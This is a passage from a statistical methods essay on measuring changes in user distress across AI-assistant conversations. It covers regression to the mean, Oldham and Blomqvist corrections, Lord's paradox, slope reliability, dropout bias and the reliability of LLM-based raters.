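With equal spreads and a start-end correlation of 0.5, the observed slope is −0.5, so the score falls half a point more for each extra point of initial distress. The general assistant's rater has a reliability of 0.8, so k is 0.2 and the corrected slope is −0.3 ÷ 0.8 = −0.375. Users with higher true distress did calm down more, but in the example this was only because their bad moods passed. If the developer counts passing moods as error too, k becomes 0.5 and the corrected slope is zero.

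The answer depends on k, which a developer can't estimate from one start score and one end score per user. A developer who takes repeated measurements has to decide how far apart they can be and still measure the same state. A passing mood counts as part of the true score if the measurements are a minute apart, but as error if they are on different days.

Blomqvist's estimate is also imprecise in small samples. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) found that, in simulations with 100 individuals, its sampling variance was about twice that of the uncorrected slope. Below 50 individuals, it sometimes produced extreme values. Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and comparing it with the value expected if true change doesn't depend on true baseline, which is the reliability minus 1. For a rater with a reliability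 of 0.8, that means testing against −0.2 instead of 0. A log of thousands of conversations reduces the sampling problem, but the developer still needs to know the rater's reliability.

Oldham (1962) proposed correlating the change with the average of the start and end scores, which requires no estimate of the measurement error. The start score is subtracted in the change but added in the average, so its error lowers the covariance between them. Error in the end score raises the covariance, and the two effects cancel if both errors have the same variance. The covariance equals half the difference between the end variance and the start variance, so Oldham's correlation is zero exactly when the two variances are equal.

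Oldham's method is based on the idea that if the most distressed users calm down most, users' scores should be closer together by the end. When the start-end correlation is 0.5 and the variance is 5 both times, the ordinary correlation of change with baseline is −0.5 and Oldham's is 0. If the variance instead falls from 5 to 3, the ordinary correlation is −0.67 and Oldham's is −0.29. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* recommends looking at the ratio of the variances together with the start-end correlation.

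Oldham's method assumes that users' responses vary little for reasons unrelated to their baseline. Such variation widens the spread of the end scores and can hide a real tendency for users who start high to improve more. Fontanari and Santos therefore reject equal variances in the start and end scores as proof that change doesn't depend on the baseline. Chiolero and colleagues add that the method estimates how change relates to the level halfway through rather than to the starting level. They simulated the body mass index of 500 children and found that Oldham's correlation was biased in many cases, while Blomqvist's method was right on average if they supplied the correct error variance.

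Tu and Gilthorpe reviewed these methods in 2007 and disputed the common belief that Blomqvist's was better. They argued that individual differences in response also cause regression to the mean, and that correcting for measurement error does not remove this regression. The CBU statistics Wiki's *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change* explains that they showed Oldham's correlation is equivalent to comparing variances and recommended it for testing whether the baseline influences change.

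The example of the general assistant shows why the two sides disagree. Blomqvist's −0.375 correctly describes how true change relates to true baseline, and Oldham's zero correctly indicates that the users have not become more alike. A developer who wants to know whether the assistant does more for distressed users should probably give more weight to the zero. Neither number separates the assistant's effect from changes that would have happened without it.

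Oldham's method also misleads when the analyst selects conversations by their baseline. Among the most distressed tenth of users at the start, start scores have a variance of only about 0.8 because the selection excludes all lower scores. It doesn't restrict their end scores, which have a variance of about 4. Oldham's correlation in this group is +0.66, as if the users who started worst had improved least, even though the correlation for all users is zero.

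### Floors and ceilings

Many raters use short scales, for instance five steps from "very negative" to "very positive". A user who starts at "very negative" cannot be scored as getting worse. Someone who goes from despair to planning suicide may get the lowest score both times, so the measured change is zero.

The limits of a scale also distort averages. Suppose 100 users start at the lowest step, and 30 of them then get better by the equivalent of one step, 30 get worse by as much and 40 stay the same. The true average change is zero, but the scale records only the 30 improvements, so the measured average is a gain of 0.3 steps. At the top of the scale, contented users can only be recorded as staying the same or getting worse.

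Limits on a scale's range strengthen the negative relation between baseline and change. The CBU statistics Wiki cites a 2021 paper by Lum, Kabir and Bak-Coleman showing that, for percentages, the correlation between the two is restricted to a range of mainly negative values. Oldham's method doesn't solve this problem. If many users finish at "no distress", their end scores bunch together because the scale stops there, and the smaller variance looks like evidence that the most distressed users improved most.

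Stroke researchers have argued over similar problems with the proportional recovery rule, which holds that patients regain a fixed share of the function they have lost. They measure lost function as the maximum score minus the baseline. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows algebraically that the slope of recovery on lost function and the slope of the end score on the baseline always add up to 1. If patients' end scores were unrelated to their baselines, the recovery slope would be exactly 1, meaning that each extra point of lost function would be associated with an extra point of recovery. An analyst could similarly find that an assistant relieves a fixed share of its users' distress even if the distress in their last messages is unrelated to how they felt at the start.

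A scale with more steps below "very negative" would leave room to record a decline. The rater would still have to distinguish those steps reliably, and few ordinary conversations would provide examples of the lowest ones.

### Lord's paradox

When two groups start at different levels, two ways of comparing their change can give different answers. Lord (1967) imagined a university that weighs its students in September and June to study the effect of its dining hall food. The men's average weight is the same both times, and so is the women's. One statistician subtracts the September weights from the June weights, finds an average change of zero in both groups and concludes that the men and women did not differ in how much they gained. Another uses regression to compare men and women with the same September weight, and finds that the men gained more.

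The two methods can even favour opposite groups. Suppose a developer compares distress between people who chose an emotional support app and people who chose a general assistant. Suppose also that in both groups, each extra point of distress at the start predicts an extra half point at the end.

| | Support app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average start | 7 | 4 |
| Average end | 6 | 4 |
| Average change | −1 | 0 |
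| Predicted end for a user who starts at 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

Users of the support app did 1 point better than users of the general assistant when compared on change scores. In the regression, they did half a point worse than users of the general assistant who started out equally distressed, and this gap is the same at every starting level. Using the change score as the outcome of the regression would give the same half-point difference, because the regression includes the baseline score, as Clifton and Clifton show.

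The change scores show which group's average fell more, while the regression shows which group ended lower among users with the same starting score. Both descriptions are correct. To claim that the app caused the difference, the developer needs to know how the app's users would have fared with the general assistant, which the table doesn't show.

Suppose the app's users have long-standing depression and their usual level is 7. An app user who starts at 6 is having a good evening and will tend to drift back up, while a user of the general assistant who starts at 6 is having a bad evening and will tend to drift down. Matching these two users makes the app look harmful because of a lasting difference between them. Comparing change scores is better here, provided both groups would have changed by the same amount with the same product. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*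 demonstrates the risk of adjusting in such a case. In its simulations nobody's true score changed, yet a characteristic associated with the true score appeared to influence change once the model adjusted for the baseline.

Suppose instead that everyone comes from the same population and people choose the app on evenings when they feel especially bad. Their average fall of 1 point then includes regression to the mean, and an analyst who compares change scores will wrongly attribute that part of the fall to the app. The regression model that adjusts for starting distress gives a better estimate of the app's effect, because it compares people who were equally distressed when they made the choice.

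However, the accuracy of this adjustment depends on how reliably the baseline was measured. If baseline scores within each group have a reliability of 0.8, measurement error has flattened the regression line, and the slope for true baselines would be 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. With that slope, the app's estimated disadvantage shrinks from 0.5 points to about 0.13.

Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, reproduced the dining-hall story in simulated data with a true effect of 6.0 kg at any fixed starting weight. Change scores estimated the effect at 0.0 kg. Regression gave 6.0 kg with perfectly measured baselines but 7.8 kg with realistic measurement error, and averaging two baseline measurements reduced this to 7.0 kg. They object to the usual explanation that the two methods answer different questions. They argue that a researcher who wants the effect of the diet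 on change is asking one question, and that the two methods are typically biased in opposite directions. They would use change scores only where the choice of group is plausibly unrelated to the baseline. Tennant and colleagues knew the true effect because they set it in the simulation. A developer working from a log doesn't know it, and has to argue for one account of how users came to choose the app.

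### What a randomised comparison group settles

Random assignment removes the need for that argument. If chance decides which users get the app, the two groups will, on average, start at the same level and contain the same mix of users having a bad evening and users with lasting troubles. Regression to the mean then lowers distress equally in both groups, so it cancels out when the developer compares them. Senn (2019) points out in *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing* that the two analyses have the same expected result in a randomised trial.

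Randomly assigned groups can still start a particular trial at different levels. Suppose the app has no effect, its group happens to start 0.4 points more distressed, and the start-end correlation is 0.5. The app's group should end 0.2 points higher, so the app looks harmful if the developer compares only the end scores. Comparing change scores makes it look helpful by the same 0.2 points. Adjusting for the baseline by regression gives the correct answer of zero, and Clifton and Clifton recommend it for every such trial. It is also more precise, so with a correlation of 0.5 it needs about a quarter fewer users than comparing either end scores or change scores.

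The developer has to randomise individual users, and enough of them. Senn (2022), in *Lauding Lord*, considers a version of the dining-hall study in which students have already chosen between two halls and the university randomly assigns one diet to each hall. The university can't separate the effect of the diet from that of the hall, however many students it weighs. A developer who releases a new version of an assistant in one country and keeps the old one in another has the same problem, even with a million users in each country.

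Random assignment also only allows comparison with whatever the other group received. A trial of two assistants can show which one leaves users calmer, but it needs a third group that spends the same time without AI to show whether either assistant is better than none.

Analysts can still study the most distressed users in such a trial if they select them by their first message. Users write it before the assistant replies, so the selection works the same way in both groups. Selecting by the worst message of the conversation can bias the comparison, because the assistant may have helped cause that message. If one assistant upsets many users who were fine at the start, its selected group will include many people who would soon have recovered anyway, and the more harmful assistant may appear to produce the larger improvement.

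## Slopes and turn-to-turn changes

A longer conversation doesn't reduce the error in a change score, while the error in a slope shrinks quickly as the number of messages grows. But slopes require assumptions about what happens between the first and last messages, and about why the user stops writing.

### The error in a fitted slope

Suppose a user's true state follows a straight line and each turn score misses that line by an independent random error with variance σ². The error variance of the fitted slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the turns from the middle of the conversation. Raudenbush and Liu (2001), in *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power*, give this sum for n evenly spaced turns as n(n² − 1) ÷ 12, so

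error variance of slope = 12σ² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

For the eight messages of the woman dreading her meeting, the sum is 42, the same number used to calculate her slope. Doubling the length of a conversation cuts the error variance to about an eighth, because there are twice as many scores and they cover twice the distance.

The reliability of the slope follows the same pattern as the other reliabilities:

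reliability of slope = variance of true slopes ÷ (variance of true slopes + error variance of slope)

Willett proposed this index in 1989, and *Longitudinal Design Considerations to Optimize Power to Detect Variances and Covariances* (Rast and Hofer, 2014) uses it to compare study designs. With two turns, the error variance is 2σ², and the formula gives the reliability of an ordinary change score.

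If a rater scores sentiment from −1 to +1, its errors on each turn have a standard deviation of 0.3, and users' true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.02 points per turn, then the error variance of a slope estimated from six turns is 12 × 0.09 ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.0051. The variance of the true slopes is 0.0004, so the reliability is 0.0004 ÷ 0.0055, or 0.07. The table gives the same calculation for longer conversations, with two simpler measures for comparison.

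| Turns | Standard error of slope | Reliability of slope | Reliability of last third minus first third | Reliability of last score minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 34 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The slope is almost pure noise at six turns, and at 34 it looks reliable enough for decisions about individuals. Real studies seldom measure slopes that reliably. Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018) calculated Willett's index from the published results of long-running studies of development and ageing in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance in Latent Growth Curve*. The values ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, with a median of 0.36.

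Raw slopes can mislead when conversations differ in length. If a developer searches for slopes steeper than 0.06 in either direction, about 42% of the six-turn conversations will qualify but only 0.4% of the 34-turn ones, even though steep true slopes are equally rare in both. A list of the "worst conversations" will therefore consist almost entirely of short ones. Raudenbush and Liu advise against using raw slopes to judge individuals and prefer estimates that pull each slope toward the average, much as Lord's formula does for change scores. A six-turn slope 0.10 above the average would keep only 7% of that distance.

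Short conversations are more useful for comparing two assistants. Raudenbush and Liu show that the power to detect a difference in average slope depends on the number of people multiplied by the reliability, so more conversations can make up for lower reliability. A developer would need about 3.5 times as many ten-turn conversations as 34-turn ones to detect the same difference, or 13 times as many six-turn ones, but most developers have plenty of short conversations.

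### What the figure for 34 turns assumes

The reliability of 0.94 holds only if errors are independent, each user's state changes in a straight line, the rater does not drift, and users keep moving apart at the same rate for all 34 turns. By then, a user whose slope is one standard deviation above average would have gained 0.66 points relative to the average user, a third of the whole scale. If long conversations instead contain no more total change than six-turn ones, spread over more messages, the standard deviation of the true slopes at 34 turns would be about 0.003, and the reliability would fall to 0.25.

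Errors often persist from one turn to the next. A rater that reads each message together with the earlier ones may carry a misreading forward, and a sarcastic user may stay sarcastic for five messages. If neighbouring errors correlate at 0.5, errors two turns apart at 0.25 and so on, the slope's reliability at 34 turns drops to 0.85. If neighbouring errors correlate at 0.8, it drops to 0.72. Errors that last for several turns and then fade cause this drop, since an error that stays constant for the whole conversation cancels out, as it does in a change score. Woodruff and Houston examined this weakness of Willett's formula in *Growth-Rate Reliability in Longitudinal Measurement* (1994), which covers how the covariances between measurements and the intervals between them affect reliability.

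Besides the rater's mistakes, the 0.3 also has to include real disturbances that move a person off their trend line on one occasion. Brandmaier and colleagues distinguish these from measurement error. An angry text from a partner halfway through a chat could be one such disturbance. A better rater would reduce only the measurement error.

Drift is worse than random error because adding turns doesn't reduce its effect on the slope. If the rater's scores drift upward by 0.01 per turn as users become more practical, every slope is 0.01 too high. If the drift varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.01, true slopes, whose variance is 0.0004, can account for at most 80% of the variance in measured slopes (0.0004 ÷ 0.0005). The formula would still give a reliability close to 1 for a very long conversation, because it counts differences in drift as true differences in slope. Willett wrote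 that "with sufficient waves added, the influence of fallible measurement rapidly dwindles to zero", but this doesn't hold for drift because the errors aren't independent.

According to *Beyond Usage Time*, a paper on digital therapies, fewer than 20% of psychotherapy patients improve in a straight line, and many gain most in the early sessions and then level off. Suppose a user's distress follows the second pattern, falling from 7 to 3 over the first five messages and staying at 3. If she sends ten messages in all, the slope of a line fitted to her scores is −0.42 per turn. If she sends 34 because she enjoys the conversation, the slope is −0.05, about a ninth as steep, even though she felt the same relief.

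Mohiyeddini recommends fitting separate slopes to separate phases and choosing the number of phases based on theory and model fit. This accounts for the curve but loses much of the gain in precision. With the numbers in the table, splitting a 34-turn conversation into two halves lowers the reliability of each slope from 0.94 to 0.64.

Developers also have to decide whether to calculate a slope against message number or clock time. If a user sends five messages in ten minutes and a sixth the next morning, neither slope describes the AI's effect well. A slope against message number treats the overnight gap the same as the short gaps between earlier messages. A slope against clock time depends almost entirely on the difference between the sixth score and the average of the first five, so it mostly measures the effect of a night's sleep and whatever else happened in between.

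The precision of a slope also depends on how much clock time the measurements span. Rast and Hofer point out that five evenly spaced measurements over eight years have four times the sum of squared distances from their mean time as five over four years. If distress changes with clock time rather than with each message, going from 10 messages to 20 in the same half hour cuts the slope's error variance by a little under half. Going from 10 to 20 by doubling the length of the conversation cuts it by about seven eighths. A user who sends many short messages therefore provides less information about change than the message count suggests, and even less if the rater's errors persist.

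### Averaging the first and last few messages

Gelman and Park show in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* that a slope equals a weighted average of the rates of change between all pairs of scores, with each pair weighted by the square of the time between them. In a ten-turn conversation, the first and last messages are nine turns apart, so that pair has 81 times the weight of two neighbouring messages, and the middle of the conversation contributes little to the slope.

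Dropping the middle third of the messages therefore loses very little precision. If the straight-line model is correct, the difference between the averages of the last and first thirds is 89% as efficient as the slope, meaning that the slope's error variance is 89% as large as the difference's. Comparing the two halves is only 75% as efficient as the slope, because the messages near the middle add noise but hardly any contrast. The table above shows the small loss in reliability from dropping the middle third.

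Brandmaier, Lindenberger and McCormick (2024) argue in *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* that, if change is linear, the best way to schedule six measurements over three years is to take three at the start and three at the end. The sum of squared distances from the mean measurement time is then 13.5, compared with 6.3 for six evenly spaced measurements. This works only if the errors within each cluster are independent, which is probably not true of three messages about the same worry typed within a minute.

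For conversations, I think averaging the first few and last few messages is usually better, because the result depends less on the shape of the path between them. The user whose distress fell from 7 to 3 and stayed there gets a change of −3 from her first three and last three messages, whether she sends 10 or 34. Averages also depend less on exactly when the user stops. The woman with the meeting has a change of −3 using averages of three, and leaving one message earlier would have moved it by only 0.3 points instead of 2.

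With a rater error of 1 point, her slope of −0.5 has a standard error of 1 ÷ √42 = 0.15, so it is more than three standard errors from zero. Her reliable change index, by contrast, was well within the range of error. The slope's apparent certainty depends on the assumptions that her distress followed a straight line and that the errors around it were independent, and eight messages are too few to check them.

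### Turn-to-turn changes

Each turn-to-turn change contains the measurement errors from both turns but only one turn's worth of true change. In the sentiment example, the error variance is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 and the true variance is 0.0004. A single turn-to-turn change therefore has a reliability of about 0.002 as a measure of a user's trend. Averaging all the changes helps less than one might expect, because the average is the change score divided by the number of steps.

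Noise in these changes also has a pattern that is easy to mistake for psychology. Suppose a user's state never changes and the errors in three successive scores are e1, e2 and e3. The first change is e2 − e1 and the next is e3 − e2. If e2 happens to be high, it raises the first change and lowers the second. The covariance of the two changes is −σ² and each has a variance of 2σ², so their correlation is

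−σ² ÷ 2σ² = −0.5

Changes that are not adjacent are uncorrelated. Statisticians call such a series a first-order moving average. In the notation of *Moving Average Processes*, each value is the current random shock plus θ times the previous shock, and here θ is −1.

On a distress scale, a rise followed by a fall looks like a setback followed by a recovery. After a rise of 0.6, the best prediction for the next step is a fall of 0.3. If the scores never tie, a fall follows a rise two times in three. A researcher who counts how often an assistant "repairs" a bad moment could therefore report a 67% repair rate for an assistant that has no effect on anyone.

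A developer can partly check for this by comparing scores across gaps of different lengths. If the scores vary only through independent noise, those five turns apart differ by no more on average than neighbouring ones. If users' states wander, distant scores differ more, and the correlation between successive changes moves from −0.5 toward zero. It would be −0.33 if the state moved by an independent random step at each turn with the same variance as the rater's error. But errors that persist also pull the correlation toward zero. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors, it would be −0.25 even if no user's state had changed. A correlation of −0.5 therefore strongly suggests noise, but a weaker one is little evidence that users' states changed.

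Turn-to-turn changes are still useful for finding a sudden large shift, which a slope would spread over the whole conversation. In the sentiment example, their noise has a standard deviation of 0.42, so a drop of a full point stands out. However, a conversation of 34 turns has 33 such changes, and noise alone would produce about six jumps of that size, up or down, in every ten conversations. Comparing the average of several messages before the suspected shift with the average of several after it would estimate its size more reliably.

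### Users who leave when they feel better or worse

In a chat, the user decides when to stop, and that decision may depend on the state the developer wants to measure. The discussion so far has instead treated the number of turns as fixed by the design, as it is in a study with scheduled visits.

Suppose each user's distress is equally likely to be 4 or 6 at each message, whatever the assistant writes. Everyone sends at least two messages, and from the second message on, they leave as soon as their distress is 4. The first scores average 5, and every last score is 4. The average change is therefore −1, and the fitted slopes average about −0.7 per turn, although nobody's distress has an underlying downward trend. If users left on reaching 6 instead, the same assistant would appear to raise distress by 1 point. A perfect rater would give the same result, because the users really are calm (or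 upset) when they leave.

In this example, the developer could avoid the error by averaging the scores of everyone still writing at each message number. That average stays at 5.

The same method fails if users differ in how they respond. Suppose everyone starts at 7. Half improve by one point per message and leave after message 4, when their score is 4. The other half stay at 7 and leave after message 10. The average score of those still writing falls from 7 to 5.5 over the first four messages, then jumps back to 7 at message 5, although no one got worse. In this case, averaging the change within each conversation gives the right answer, an improvement of 1.5 points.

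After reading the reliability table, a developer might analyse only conversations of at least ten turns. In this example, that would leave exactly the users whom the assistant didn't help, and the developer would conclude that it helps no one. Requiring long conversations makes slopes more precise, but the users who remain may be very different from those excluded.

Psychotherapy researchers have argued about this problem for decades. The average patient improves fast at first and then more slowly, which some researchers take to mean that each further session helps less. Barkham and colleagues (1996) explained the pattern differently. In their good-enough level model, people stay until they have improved enough, so fast improvers leave early and the later averages come from slow ones. *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions* (Payne, Stringer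 and colleagues, 2025) describes this as selection bias and compares it to drug trials with flexible doses, where the patients who need the most medicine tend to improve least.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Good-Enough Level (GEL) Literature* (Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2021) covers 15 studies with 114,123 clients. Clients in longer treatments improved more slowly and started with somewhat worse symptoms (a correlation of 0.15). The review found no overall association between treatment length and outcome, though the estimate was very imprecise. Levelling-off curves were more common in short treatments and straight lines in long ones, so the early burst of improvement isn't wholly a product of averaging. Results also varied with the method used. Barkham proposed the good-enough level model, but the evidence for slower change in longer treatments comes from several research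 groups. Chat users can leave more easily than therapy clients, so I expect the selection to be at least as strong among them.

Whether ordinary statistical methods can handle dropout depends on why users leave. The usual tool is a linear mixed model, a regression that gives each user a separate starting level and slope. According to *Regression methods for investigating risk factors of chronic kidney disease outcomes*, such a model is adequate if people drop out for unrelated reasons or for reasons that depend only on scores already observed, but not if dropout depends on unrecorded values. Chat users never see their turn scores, so they act on how they feel, which the scores capture only in part.

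Joint modelling is the standard remedy. It fits two linked equations together, one for how the user's state changes over time and one for the chance of leaving at each moment, which may depend on the user's state at that point. If people leave sooner when they are worse, the estimated average path accounts for this. *Analyzing mHealth Engagement* applies the method to weekly use of a health app.

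Touraine, Cuer and colleagues (2023), in *When a joint model should be preferred over a linear mixed model*, compared the two models on quality-of-life questionnaires from 335 patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer. Patients with poorer quality of life died sooner. In the group on standard treatment, the ordinary model estimated that overall quality of life improved with a slope of 0.63, while the joint model estimated 0.31. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, but simulations confirmed that the ordinary model overestimates the slope in this situation.

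In the same simulations, the bias was larger in the group where more patients died, so the ordinary model understated the benefit of the better treatment. Similarly, an assistant that drives unhappy users away could look better than one that keeps them talking, because those users leave before sending their worst messages.

Joint modelling only partly solves the problem for conversations. *Modelling variable dropout in randomised controlled trials with longitudinal outcomes* notes that the standard version treats all dropout as a single process, whatever the reason for leaving. If some users leave because they are relieved and others because they are upset, the two effects can cancel out, and the model may find no link between distress and leaving. The version that Touraine and colleagues use also ties leaving to the person's smooth underlying path. It would not help in the example of users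 who leave at 4, because their paths are flat and their leaving depends on a passing mood, which the model treats as error.

No model can recover the missing information without assumptions of this kind. With simulated users, researchers can fix the number of turns in advance. With real users, a developer could survey a random sample of them about their mood an hour after they leave, which would at least make the time of the last measurement independent of mood.

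## The reliability of automatic raters

In the calculations so far, the size of the rater's error was known. In practice, a developer has to estimate it. Rerunning a rater on identical messages doesn't measure the effect of the user's wording or the error that comes from the choice of model or instructions.

### Splitting the error by source

Generalizability theory, which estimates how much variance each source of error contributes, can cover these choices too. For a language-model rater, the main sources are the wording of the prompt, the choice of model and variation between runs. To estimate each one's contribution, researchers score the same texts several times with every combination of prompt and model.

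*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated data, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about any real model. Three models score the appropriateness of 120 requests written by learners of English, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model scores every request five times with each of four prompts, which gives 7,200 scores.

| Source | What it means | Variance |
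|---|---|---|
| Text | Some texts score higher under all prompts and models | 1.089 |
| Prompt | Some prompts produce higher scores for all texts | 0.053 |
| Model | Some models give higher scores to all texts | 0.077 |
| Text × prompt | Prompts rank the texts differently | 0.052 |
| Text × model | Models rank the texts differently | 0.154 |
| Prompt × model | A prompt's effect on the level depends on the model | 0.009 |
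| Text × prompt × model | Particular combinations rank the texts differently | 0.072 |
| Run and remainder | The same setup gives a different score next time | 0.108 |

If the scores are used to rank texts, only the sources that can change the ranking count as error. For a single call to one model with one prompt,

generalizability = 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

Repeated runs of the same setup agree at 0.93, because this check counts ranking tendencies specific to one model and one prompt as true differences between texts. If the score itself also matters, as with an alarm that goes off at 8, differences in scoring severity count as error too, and the figure drops to 0.67.

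Averaging scores across prompts, models or runs divides the error from each by the number used. Averaging five runs of the same setup reduces only the error in the last row of the table and raises generalizability from 0.74 to 0.78. Averaging four calls spread over two models and two prompts reduces all four errors and raises generalizability to 0.88.

Kishore accepts that researchers can treat the models as fixed, which gives higher reliability figures, but the scores then describe only how those particular models rate the texts. A developer who wants to measure distress itself needs the lower figure, which counts disagreement between models, even if they will only ever use one model.

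Real raters show a similar gap. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each. With the variance estimates from that study, the same formulas give a reliability of 0.91 across runs of the same model but only 0.72 across models.

The gap also depends on the quality being rated. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models identical instructions for scoring 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures. On average, only 34% of the variance in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. For sentiment the figure was 74%, which is encouraging, but the transcripts averaged about 3,900 words and a chat message may have ten. More explicit instructions did not guarantee agreement. The figure was 4% when the models had to count specific words, such as names and dates,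 and divide by the length of the text.

The choice of prompt may affect ratings less than the choice of model. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of real ratings, found that prompts contributed little variance compared with other sources. If a developer can make a second call per message, using a second model is therefore probably better than using a second prompt.

### When a reliability figure describes the texts

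Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every point. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, measures how consistently the ten points rank the answers. On the 180 answers with usable output, it was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect rater would have scored almost the same as the model, so the coefficient reflects the answers and checklists, not the quality of the rater. Comparing the model's verdicts with the correct ones showed that it was wrong on 4.7% of points, almost always because it accepted a point that the answer didn't contain.

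The close match was partly luck. Errors at the same rate but scattered at random would have lowered the coefficient to 0.47, but this model's errors clustered in particular answers, which kept the coefficient higher. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.7%, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality.

The same mistake is easy to make with turn scores. A developer might treat the eight messages of a conversation as eight questions on a test and calculate a coefficient for how consistently they rank users. If some users are calm throughout and others upset throughout, the coefficient will be high even for a mediocre rater. But a rater that tracks every change correctly will get a low coefficient if users' distress rises and falls at different points.

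Reliability figures for turn scores are hard to interpret unless developers also report the spread of the scores and what they repeated. Zhu argues that any claim about the rater itself needs either correct labels or deliberate variation in the rater's instructions. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) vary the instructions by adding typos, line breaks and synonyms. But they also treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to be a judge. Zhu objects that the measured reliability still depends on how much the scored samples differ.

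### Measured agreement, severity and version changes

Even when the same automatic rater scores the same text again, its ratings sometimes agree poorly. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Over three runs on MT-Bench, a test set for chatbots, alpha ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 to 0.56 for Qwen 3.

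Newer models can do much better, depending on what they rate. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, score 18 simulated counselling sessions three times. They report intraclass correlations, which, like reliability, give the share of variance that comes from differences between the sessions. These were 0.90 to 0.95 for how well the counsellor worked in partnership with the client, but only 0.33 to 0.66 for how well the counsellor softened the client's arguments against changing.

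Repeatable scores could still be far from expert opinion. All four models rated overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than a panel of counselling experts did, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts agreed poorly among themselves, with a single-rater correlation between 0.20 and 0.26 for most qualities, so their average is also an imperfect standard.

Errors in the input can make automatic ratings less consistent. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, used LLMs to estimate anxiety and depression from transcribed speech. Two models were highly consistent across runs even when the transcripts contained errors, but the consistency of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.82 to 0.36 when 10% of the words were wrong. Hurried typing in a chat might have a similar effect.

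The evidence closest to turn scores comes from *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026). The study compared models' ratings of nine emotions in 450 utterances from therapy transcripts with those of trained students. With GPT-4o-mini, agreement was below 0.5 for fear, anxiety and depression. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it ranged from 0.66 for depression to 0.80 for disgust and enjoyment. These coefficients are for averaged ratings and would be lower for single ones. The plain correlations were 0.53 to 0.71. The choice of model therefore matters for the emotions that a distress score is supposed to capture.

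Models also differ greatly in severity, meaning how high or low they tend to score. The 12 models in Sunkavalli's study differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, yet their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Constant differences in level don't affect a correlation, so a developer who chose a rater by its correlation with human scores would not notice them.

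A new model version can also change how harshly an automatic rater scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift in every pair, from 19 to 133 points. The largest shift came from a routine upgrade within one model family and would have made a group of students seem much worse at writing, although their essays hadn't changed. One model became unavailable during the study.

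Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions of the rater was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. A developer who tracks distress from month to month could keep a fixed set of messages and rescore it whenever the rater changes.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Differences in level between raters don't affect change scores if they are constant, as when one rater adds 2 points to every message. Averaging over models helps more with errors in ranking than with errors in level. In the earnings-call study, Boustanifar and Mansouri found that averaging all seven models gave sufficiently reliable rankings for ten of the 13 measures but sufficiently reliable levels for only five.

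But severity isn't always constant. Sunkavalli found that on two of four sets of English essays, models compressed the scale by scoring weak essays relatively generously and strong ones relatively harshly. The pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one human rater's scores and compared the models' scores with another's, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the result. Compression makes changes look smaller. If a rater squeezes distress scores from a range of 0 to 10 into a range of 3 to 7, a user whose distress truly falls from 8 to 3 will be scored as going from 6.2 to 4.2, a drop of 2 points instead of 5.

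Rating errors that depend on a message's length or topic don't average out if length or topic changes during the conversation. Kishore made the simulated models score longer texts higher, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. This bias didn't show up in the reliability figures or in the agreement with human raters. If a distress rater had the same bias, and users' last messages were typically two standard deviations shorter than their first, average distress would seem to fall by 0.46 points even if nobody felt calmer. A rater that scores a practical tone as calm would create a similar fall if messages became more practical.

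The rater's input also changes with a message's position, because the first message may be rated alone and the fortieth with the whole earlier transcript. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) show in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that extra context can change the score of an unchanged text. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and had earlier received a particular low score. They picked that score at random, so it contained no information about quality. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note, by as much as 0.7 points. In a follow-up test on one model and task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the note reduced the effect.

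When Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at selected models, adding the note made a large difference, while changing the earlier score within the tested range made little. This could be a serious problem for a system that shows the rater the previous turn's score. The rater judges the first message, which is the baseline, without an earlier score and every later message with one. This could create a false change right after the first message.

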